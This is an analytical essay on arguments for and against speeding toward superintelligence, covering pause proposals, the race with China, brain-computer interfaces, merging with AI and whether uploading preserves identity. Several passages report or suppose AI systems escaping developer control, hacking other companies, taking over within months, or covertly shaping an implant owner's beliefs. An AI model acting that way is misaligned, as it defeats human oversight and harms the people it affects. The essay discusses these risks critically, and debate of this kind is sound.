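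A science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind in 2002. It included a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome without any thought. He compared this with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". Natural selection produces eyes and wings without being wise or kind, and a superintelligence could likewise pursue any goal. He concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

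Yudkowsky then stopped racing to build superintelligence. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says that AI researchers can easily imagine a rival beating them, but the possibility of their own mistake killing six billion people does not seem real to them. He adds that even the most careful project could fail if it was not careful enough.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on the same essay that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that he had already found basic problems that other builders were ignoring, and that nobody could see what the task required while worrying about rivals and time. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led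 to a good outcome.

Legg was right that one cautious group cannot protect the world from careless ones, and Nesov was right that joining the careless groups does not help either, so somebody has to slow all the projects down. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence and international monitoring of the chips that developers would need. In a follow-up, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) pointed to AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's control that summer and hacked other companies.

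A global ban would need the kind of coercion that Yudkowsky rejected in 2000. In 2008 he still thought most of the warnings about government regulation were correct. His earlier worry about rogue states is also a reason to make any ban global.

### How much should his reversal count?

Yudkowsky came to reject the premise that a superintelligence would be good no matter how people built it. His change of mind does not make the argument's other premise, that a superweapon might come first, any less likely than it was in 2000. But without the premise he rejected, building superintelligence sooner is risky, and how risky depends on how well the builders have prepared.

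His account weakens the original case as testimony. He kept the same plan while his reasons for it changed, which suggests those reasons were not what had convinced him. Other people who want to hurry may have better reasons, but they can ask themselves whether any discovery about the dangers would make them slow down.

His reversal is weaker evidence that his present view is correct. He used to be more certain that superintelligences would be kind than that the sun would rise, and he now argues almost as firmly that they would kill everyone. In 2008, a reader asked how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. His insight in 2002 also established only that a powerful AI *could* have worthless goals, not how likely such goals are in systems that companies train on human writing.

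### The race with China

In the most common version of the argument today, the danger is a rival country's AI rather than a different weapon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), says that building AI too fast would be reckless and that companies must improve their models more slowly.

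Yudkowsky could not have used this argument in 2000, because he thought a superintelligence would treat everyone alike, no matter who built it. Who wins the race matters only if the winner can control the machine, since an AI that escapes control is as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two dangers interact. Suppose careful development has a 10% risk of catastrophe and hurried development a 30% risk. A country that hurries is sure to win, but a careful one may lose to a rival that hurries, and a world led by the rival is worth half as much as one led by the careful country. If catastrophe is worth 0 and winning without one is worth 1, hurrying is worth 0.7 on average. Being careful is worth 0.9 if the country still wins and 0.35 if it loses, so it is the better choice as long as the chance of losing is below about 36%. If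 hurrying had an 80% risk of catastrophe, being careful would be better even with an 87% chance of losing.

People who disagree about racing China therefore often disagree about how dangerous a hurried AI would be and how long the American lead is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to hold China back. But he thinks Anthropic also speeds up the race. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies will copy, which works best if Anthropic is ahead, and he concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

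In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

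A supporter of racing would answer that this plan gives up part of the lead before getting anything in return, and that China could use the talks to catch up. Lifland's fallback limits this danger, but only if American officials can tell in time that the talks have failed. But if Lifland is right about how long the safety work will take, winning by a few months would not leave enough time to make the machine safe.

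### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Another objection to a pause is that if chips kept improving while companies weren't training bigger models, the first company to start again could make a huge leap, leaving safety researchers with no intermediate models to learn from. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this idea of a "compute overhang" in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as a reason to prefer that AGI come sooner.

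The size of the leap depends on what the pause covers. If AI chips improve by 30% a year, a company that waits five years can buy 3.7 times as much computing for the same money. That is less than one year of the industry's recent growth, since the computing used in training runs has been increasing fourfold annually. The leap would be far bigger if companies kept buying chips throughout the pause, so a pause that also limited their stocks of chips would avoid most of the problem.

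Researchers could also accumulate better methods. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and proposes letting companies keep training models but requiring them to test each new one for a fixed period before using it internally.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, makes almost the opposite objection. Progress now depends on enormous investment, and a pause could frighten investors away and bring on an "AI winter". On this view humanity might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But wolajacy also says that chips would keep improving in the long run, which suggests that superintelligence would come late rather than never. An opponent of pausing can fear a sudden leap or a long winter, but the more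 likely one is, the less likely the other.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In a November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would slow the feedback loop without stopping it. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI models from building their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

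Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. But the wait would slow AI much less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
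|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's models, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. If they are roughly right, the proposal falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop. He had criticised the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, and after reading the November essay he changed the figure to 85. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has also called for a pause until safety and security are much better. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s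 No Time*, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

Amodei's defenders can reply that 60 to 90 days is only a starting point, and that the wait is one of five measures. The others include mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside companies, and government power to block dangerous training. During the wait, testers could look for hidden faults in a model before it helped to design the next one, which might inherit them. Lifland supports the idea and thinks even the 14-day trial is useful practice, but wants a longer wait.

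Longer waits would help testers find problems that take time to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together. The AI Futures Project has discussed allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. But if only America waited nine months, it could lose much of its lead over China, so a wait that long probably depends on persuading China to accept the same rule.

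## Can people keep pace with AI by merging with it?

Many singularitarians, including Kurzweil, hope that people will merge their minds with superintelligent machines. If people become part of the superintelligence, its arrival is not a defeat for them, and they have less reason to delay it.

### Kurzweil, Musk and Altman

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted a "hybrid" of biological and nonbiological thinking. In later books, he predicts that the tiny robots he expects to look after the body will also enter the brain in the 2030s and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that does much of a person's thinking, to remote computers. Kurzweil sees the neocortex as a hierarchy that recognises increasingly abstract patterns, so he expects extra artificial layers to allow thoughts that nobody can have today. He forecasts that this will multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

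Elon Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. People take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly through their fingers. Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to build a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. He wants the connection to be fast enough to make people "symbiotic with AI".

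Sam Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* presents merging with AI as a way for people to survive. It argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so merging is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, Altman guessed, people would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role. Altman defines merging broadly enough to include becoming close friends with a chatbot.

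Kurzweil's version is the most demanding. It would require a device to read signals from the brain, decode them, send signals back, and let an outside computer do part of the thinking.

### Reading signals

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on very thin threads, which a robot sews into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the user tries to move a hand, software turns the brain activity into cursor movements. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant in January 2024. By November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's trials. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators had also allowed a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can ask for approval to sell a device.

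Other implants produce text or speech. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system from the BrainGate research group in which users try to type on an imaginary keyboard. Software works out the letters from brain activity, and a language model corrects the result. Researchers at Stanford in 2023 and at the University of California, Davis, in 2024 instead decoded the movements people make when they try to speak.

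| Method | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | about 24% |
| UC Davis speech implant | about 32 | 2.5% |
| BrainGate typing implant | up to 22 | 1.6% |
| Skilled typist | 120 | |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | |

These devices can transform the life of someone who cannot speak. In September 2026 the implant maker Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used her implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in her own words. *Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars* (Stoddard, 2026) describes a study that combined speech with gestures, which an animated figure performs on a screen. But a healthy person would communicate faster by typing or speaking than with any of these implants. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed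 to type using their thoughts* reports that the fastest BrainGate typist could still speak.

### Decoding meaning

Most of these systems decode attempted movements of the hand or mouth, not ideas. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas came closer to decoding ideas by using a brain scanner and a language model to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined telling. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* adds that the system could partly reconstruct the plot of a silent film, though less accurately. The system needs a scanner the size of a small room.

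Some implants can now decode inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. A Stanford team reported in 2025 that it could do this with up to 74% accuracy. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle, 2026) reports that Neuralink has also turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words but has not yet published peer-reviewed results.

A better decoder creates a new problem, because people think of many things they don't intend to say. The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that a word active in the brain may be only one of several candidates, and that people often prepare an action and then cancel it. The user therefore has to confirm what counts as a message. Prediction can reduce the number of confirmations, but as decoders improve, more of the delay comes from people deciding what they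 mean.

### Writing signals

Doctors have been sending simple signals into the nervous system for decades. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through at most about two dozen electrodes. Restoring vision has been harder. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reported that every patient with a retinal implant had remained legally blind and that the main companies in the field had gone out of business. But in a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who had lost their central vision and used a new retinal chip called PRIMA for a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before.

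Neuralink plans to stimulate the brain's visual area directly, using a chip with 1,680 channels, according to Neurotech Reports. In September 2026 Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page still listed the human trial as upcoming. The company had tested an implant in a blind cat.

Nobody has written a fact or a skill into a person's brain. Jiang doubts that more electrodes would make it possible to upload physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on the size of their hands, the strength of their muscles and years of correcting mistakes by ear, so a copy of the activity in the pianist's brain would not fit another person's body. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into a brain.

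### Thinking with an outside computer

In the last step, a computer would do part of a person's thinking, and the result would reach them as a thought rather than as words on a screen. The closest experiment, by Robert Hampson and colleagues in 2018, was on memory. In patients with epilepsy, they recorded signals from one part of the hippocampus, a brain region that forms memories. They used a mathematical model to predict the pattern that should follow in the next part, then used electrodes to impose that pattern there. The patients' short-term memory scores rose by about 37%.

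A computer took part in a mental process there, but only by strengthening a pattern the patient's own brain would normally produce. It added no knowledge or reasoning. Nobody has achieved what Kurzweil describes. Scientists do not know how neurons represent something like a legal argument, so they could not write one into a brain even with perfect electrodes.

News coverage can make this step seem closer than it is. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile of Arbaugh, Vance contrasts him with people who use AI through chat windows and writes that Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain". But his implant reads attempted movements, so to ask a chatbot something he moves a cursor, types the question and reads the answer with his eyes.

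### Merge Labs

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders announced Merge Labs, with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. The founders think electrodes will never reach enough of the brain without dangerous surgery. The ultrasound company Aleph estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain.

Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound, which can reach most of the brain and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the company also hopes to put proteins into neurons to make the neurons' activity easier to detect. The company has not said how, but gene therapy is the obvious method. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

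The proteins matter because ordinary ultrasound detects blood flow, which increases after neurons become active. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the delay at one to two seconds, long enough for a person speaking at a normal pace to say about three to five words. The paper also reports that ultrasound systems that both read and alter brain activity are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

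One of the founders, Alex Blania, says the work will probably take many years. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'* says the technology will take decades.

### Ten bits per second

Even a perfect interface might not help much if Musk is wrong about what slows people down. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

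A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character adds only about one bit of information, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key, because that does not change the text. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

Other activities give similar results, although the figures for speech and reading are several times higher.

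| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

Zheng and Meister call the belief that people think much faster than they can communicate "the Musk illusion". People could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel as if they were having all of them at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so they suggest that he use a telephone instead.

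### Is the limit in the channel or in the brain?

A typist's fingers might be what limits typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record attempt, the solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it in about seven. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Taking in the information was hardly faster than acting on it, which suggests that the hands were not the main limit.

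Neuralink's results suggest the same. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several users had passed 10 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. The test has users click on targets in a grid. If the grid has about 1,000 squares, each correct click counts as about 10 bits, so 10 bits per second means roughly one correct click a second. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second with only 15% of his electrodes working. If about 150 electrodes are enough to nearly match a mouse, adding thousands more may not make a cursor much faster.

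Musk expected a far larger improvement. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that in August 2024 he predicted implants would exceed the record "by orders of magnitude" in the following years. There is still time for that, but the test may prevent it, because the user has to see each target before clicking on it.

Paradromics has measured a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second, in a benchmark of its device. But it did this by playing sounds to sheep and decoding which sounds they had heard. The result shows that the electrodes can carry that much information, but not that a person could make choices at that rate.

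Critics say the estimate leaves out unconscious processing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a published comment in which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that unconscious control of movement uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system. An interface could use this faster activity to control a robotic body, but that would not help anyone understand a superintelligence.

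Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, accepts that people make decisions slowly, but thinks they still need fast interfaces. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a high-resolution picture to read the few characters on a licence plate. Angle also argues that people care about experience as well as decisions. In an imaginary fairground game, players throw a basketball into the left hoop when they see a cat and the right hoop when they see a dog. Each decision conveys one bit of information, but a player who only told a robot "left" or "right" would miss the fun of playing.

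These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they do not support Musk's argument. If people make deliberate choices at 10 to 50 bits per second, a faster channel cannot let them keep up with machines thousands of times faster. People can already send an AI a short request that starts hours of work. They have more trouble checking the results, because they read about five words a second and a fast language model can write fifty.

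Jiang notes that nobody has measured how fast people form plans that they never express, so a faster inner stream of thought may exist. Kurzweil could also reply that Zheng and Meister measured today's brains, whereas he wants to extend the brain. The added layers could think at any speed without waiting for the biological part, but the biological part may then have little left to do.

### Who does the thinking in a hybrid?

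Suppose a brain and an attached computer contribute equally at first, and the computer improves by 30% a year, the recent pace for AI chips at a given price. The brain contributes about 7% of the total after ten years and about 0.14% after 25. If the computer instead doubles in power every year, the brain's share falls below 0.1% in ten years.

Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that most of civilisation's intelligence would eventually be nonbiological, and a millionfold increase in intelligence would leave the brain doing about a millionth of the thinking. He argues that the result would still be human because the machines would develop from human designs. Even if it were human, it might not be the same person.

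Chess shows how a partnership between a person and a computer can change as the computer improves. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games, but with computers they drew 3–3.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. Teams of people and computers still had an edge in a 2014 tournament, winning 53 games against 42 for computers playing alone.

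The advantage did not last. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had taught itself chess in hours and beaten Stockfish, one of the best programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In a timed game today, a person who overrules a leading program usually picks a worse move. Correspondence chess players are still allowed to use computers and think for days, but nearly all top-level games are draws, so it is hard to tell whether the human adds anything.

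For perhaps twenty years after computers overtook people at chess, a person working with a computer could still play better than the best computers alone. Merging with AI could be useful for a similar period. The chess teams managed with a screen and a mouse, and a faster connection would not have helped once the human's advice had become worse than the program's.

But chess has a fixed goal, and people may contribute for longer when somebody has to decide what is worth doing. Musk makes a similar point when he describes AI as a third layer of the brain. The cortex is much larger and cleverer than the older regions that produce hunger, fear and desire, yet it spends much of its effort satisfying them. A small biological part could likewise set the goals for a huge artificial one. But the cortex serves those drives because the two evolved together. Engineers would have to make the artificial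 layer serve its owner, which is the same problem they face with any other powerful AI.

### Would merging make AI safe?

Altman's argument assumes that merging would put people and machines on the same side. Hudson (2017) objects in *We're not in the merge* that this depends on whether the machines' goals include bringing people along. If an AI's goals conflict with its owner's, a connection to the owner's brain gives it another way to achieve its own. A device that can write signals to the brain could influence what the owner believes or desires, perhaps without the owner noticing.

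Altman's own examples illustrate the danger. As evidence that the merge had begun, he wrote that phones tell people what to do and that social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted that he had become addicted to the internet. In these examples, software steers people, and a closer link could make that worse.

Merging would not end conflict between people either. If an AI does stay loyal to its owner, the owner becomes much more powerful, and an enhanced dictator could be as dangerous as a hostile machine.

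Supporters can answer that people would otherwise fall further behind. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". A good interface could help with specific problems, such as supervising AI systems, even if people never match them. But the limit of about 10 bits per second makes a large improvement unlikely.

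Timing is the more serious problem. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and brain-to-cloud connections in the 2030s, so even on his schedule people would have to live with AGI before they could merge with it. Neuralink needed about eight years to reach its first patient, and its implants still record from only a tiny part of the brain. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take about 70 years.

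OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that AI will accelerate the bioengineering and neuroscience Merge Labs needs to build a brain-computer interface. But if only a very capable AI can invent the interface, that AI has to exist first, and people have to control it before they can merge with it. They could build it and then pause while it worked on implants, as in Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and deploy it slowly.

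Someone who relies on merging with AI for safety has a reason to speed up brain implants and slow down AI, because the sooner AI arrives, the less time implants have to catch up.

### Who gets to merge?

Early users would probably need surgery, gene therapy or both, and the first devices would be expensive. Kurzweil expects prices to fall, as they did for computers. But if enhanced people think much faster, a lead of a few years could let them take control of companies and governments. An early merger could reserve the Singularity for a small group, and Yudkowsky's 2000 definition of a Singularitarian excluded anyone who wanted that.

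People who use implants also depend on the manufacturer. Zheng and Meister note that when the retinal implant companies failed, patients were left with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Someone who relied on a company's computers for part of their thinking would have far more to lose if the company went bankrupt, raised its prices or changed its software.

Merge Labs says it wants to make a device safe and accessible enough for as many people as possible. Its co-founder Sumner Norman says the technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones "if people want them". But people who don't want them may still need them to keep up with those who have them. If half the lawyers in a city can search every past case in their heads, the others will lose clients unless they get the implant too. Once they all have it, the lawyers may be no better off than before, despite having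 had surgery.

Kurzweil noticed in 2001 that some people wanted to remain "unenhanced" and still be the most intelligent beings. He thought they could not have both, but expected superhuman minds to look after them like "transcendent servants", which would take only a trivial part of those minds' intelligence. People who refuse to merge would then depend on the goodwill of minds far more powerful than their own, which merging was supposed to prevent.

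## Would a person survive merging or uploading?

Kurzweil's route to immortality ends with people storing the contents of their minds on computers, and the merger he predicts ends with machines doing nearly all of people's thinking. Neither saves a person's life unless the resulting mind is still that person's. If uploading kills a person and creates a convincing replacement, it would not have saved the people who die before it arrives. Singularitarians who want to hurry for the sake of people alive today would then have to rest their case on medicine.

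The promise that a person could survive merging or uploading depends on a theory of personal identity, which explains what makes someone the same person at different times. Philosophers separate two meanings of "the same". Two new copies of a novel are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. A person who hopes to survive uploading seems to need numerical identity with whoever wakes up in the computer, although some philosophers argue that a weaker relation would be enough.

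### Kurzweil's stream

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil points out that bodies constantly exchange their matter, so he is not the same collection of particles he was a month ago. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years though the water changes every moment. If a person is a pattern of this kind, a computer that reproduces the pattern should preserve the person. Kurzweil exaggerates the turnover, since most neurons last a lifetime and keep much of their original DNA, but his argument only requires that people survive large changes of matter.

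He then raises a difficulty himself. Suppose engineers copy his brain while he sleeps, and in the morning they tell him that the copy works and they no longer need the old brain. He would object. The copy has his pattern, but he is still there, and he might never have known that the copy existed. So sharing his pattern does not make the copy him, and destroying the original would kill him.

Next Kurzweil imagines surgeons gradually replacing his brain with equivalent artificial parts. After each operation he feels like the same man, and his friends agree. But the result is the same as if the engineers had made the copy and destroyed the original, because an artificial Ray exists and the biological one does not. If copying and destroying him kills him, gradual replacement seems to kill him too. Ordinary life would then also kill him, since his body is always replacing its own matter, and Kurzweil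 leaves this puzzle open.

### Neuron by neuron

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the best-known version of gradual replacement in *Mind Children* (1988). In it, a robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient and simulates a thin layer of the brain on a computer. The patient can press a button to switch between the real layer and the simulated one. When the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the real layer and moves on to the next, until the skull is empty.

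Yudkowsky later wrote a version in which tiny robots replace the nerve cells one at a time. Psychologists adapted it for *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of attitudes to uploading. In their story, the man's body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. They chose this ending to keep participants from thinking about two copies of the same mind.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an extract from his 2010 paper on the Singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers divides the problem of survival into two questions: would the upload be conscious, and if so, "will it be me?"

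To answer the first question, he supposes that each artificial part responds to every signal exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. Three things could then happen to the patient's consciousness during the replacement.

1. **It could vanish suddenly.** Surgeons could divide the fatal step into ten smaller ones, and then divide those again. In the end a single neuron, or a part of one, would have to make the difference between full consciousness and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.
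2. **It could fade.** Halfway through, a patient might see only in black and white while sincerely describing colours. The patient would be thinking clearly but would be completely wrong about their own experience.
3. **It could stay.** Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible outcome, and infers that a complete upload would be conscious too.

Interviewing a patient whose neurons had been replaced with artificial parts could not confirm that their consciousness had survived, because the parts guarantee that the patient will report no change whether or not anything has changed. Chalmers instead argues that it would be strange for people to be so wrong about their own minds. He also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which nobody has shown.

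### Searle against Kurzweil

The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program could be enough for a mind. In his "Chinese Room" argument of 1980, he imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules to write replies in Chinese characters, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Computers also follow rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that they understand nothing either.

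Kurzweil answers that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system. A person understands English even though no single neuron does, so the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and would still not know what the characters meant.

Kurzweil also expects future machines to convince people that they are conscious, by making people laugh and cry and by getting angry with anyone who doubts it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar points out in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) that Searle would expect the same behaviour from a machine with no mind. Kurzweil may well be right that people will believe the machines are conscious, but their belief wouldn't show that it is true.

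Searle also objected that simulating a thing does not produce it, just as a computer model of a volcano never erupts. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but notes that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on a thing's material and others only on how its parts are organised, and he uses the replacement argument to argue that consciousness depends only on organisation.

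In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described how that argument might fail. As silicon replaces the brain, a patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. This shows that behaviour could conceivably stop matching experience, but it does not fit Chalmers's case well. If every new part sends out the same signals as the old one, the remaining neurons behave as they always would have, and nothing in the brain has changed in a way that could produce the patient's new thought that they are going blind.

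### Would the upload be the same person?

Even if Chalmers is right about consciousness, a person who is uploaded might not survive. An exact twin of Chalmers would have the same kind of experiences as he does, but if someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not keep him alive. He gives one argument that a person would not survive a destructive scan, in which a machine records the brain and destroys it, and another that the person would.

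In the pessimistic argument, a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him. The biological Dave goes home to his family, while a digital Dave wakes up in a computer.

1. If the scan leaves the original alive, the digital Dave is not Dave.
2. If the digital Dave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
3. Therefore Dave does not survive a destructive scan.

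Some philosophers reject the second premise. On their "closest continuer" theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. That is the biological Dave while he lives, and the digital Dave if there is no other. But if the technicians waited an hour before destroying the original, the digital Dave would presumably become Dave when the original was destroyed, although nothing had happened to the digital Dave himself. Most people expect their survival to depend only on what happens to them.

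For the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months.

1. Dave survives each replacement.
2. If he survives each one, he survives all 100.
3. Therefore Dave survives gradual uploading.

Chalmers then speeds up the process from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives at each of these speeds, it is hard to see why he would not survive an instant replacement, which differs little from a destructive scan.

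A pessimist can say that survival comes in degrees. If each step of a gradual upload preserved 99% of whatever makes a person who they are, only about 37% would remain after 100 steps (0.99^100). Chalmers replies that, by the same reasoning, the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone.

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about the destructive scan. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before having the scan. He is reasonably confident that people would survive *gradual* uploading, and says he would happily choose it over staying in an increasingly outdated brain.

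Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends a similar position, that people can survive gradual replacement but not a scan. Weber argues that ordinary objects work the same way. A car is still the same car if mechanics replace its parts one by one over the years, but not if they throw it away and build the same model from new parts. He explains this by arguing that a lasting object causes its own later states, and that a new part becomes fully part of the object only after working alongside the old ones for a while.

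His simplified example is an object with 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, 97% of the parts are old once the process is under way. If ten change per unit, 70% are old. If all 100 change at once, none are old, and the result is a replica.

Weber is answering Wiley and Koene, who argue that the speed of replacement can't matter. Replacing 1,000 neurons per second would take about 1,000 days, and surgeons could go slightly faster each time until the replacement was instant, so any speed limit for survival would look arbitrary. Weber accepts that there must be either a sharp limit or a range of unclear cases, but says the same is true of cars. This is a fair reply. However, nobody knows how long a new part of a brain takes to become an old one, so the reply would not help a patient choose between a three-year operation and a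 three-hour one.

### What if identity is not what matters?

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the debate, thought philosophers were wrong to focus on whether the later person is identical to the original. People can survive with half their brain. Parfit imagined surgeons moving each half of a patient's brain into a different body, with both halves working. The patient cannot be numerically identical to both resulting people, because they are not identical to each other. But if one successful transplant would have saved the patient, a second success can hardly amount to death.

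Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological continuity, meaning connected memories, intentions and character, whether or not it comes with identity. On this view, Dave should regard a destructive scan as about as good as ordinary survival. But Parfit also found that the theory made his own death seem less bad. A singularitarian who uses this theory to defend uploading may have less reason to treat deaths that occur while AGI is delayed as an overwhelming loss.

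Michael Cerullo goes further and argues that consciousness itself can branch. In his theory, it continues in any being that keeps at least half of the original mind's psychological structure, so Dave would wake up both in his own body and in the computer. Cerullo draws on patients who appear to have two streams of consciousness after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains. Researchers still disagree about whether these patients have two streams.

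Branching would also be a problem for the biological Dave. Before the scan he could look forward to waking up in the computer, but afterwards he is the one who did not, and he will still grow old and die. Anyone who relies on a backup faces the same problem. Someone who makes a backup in January and dies in June has lived for months as a separate branch that ends with their death.

| View | An implant | Slow replacement of the brain | Destructive scan |
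|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a living organism | Survives | Survives while the body stays alive | Dies |
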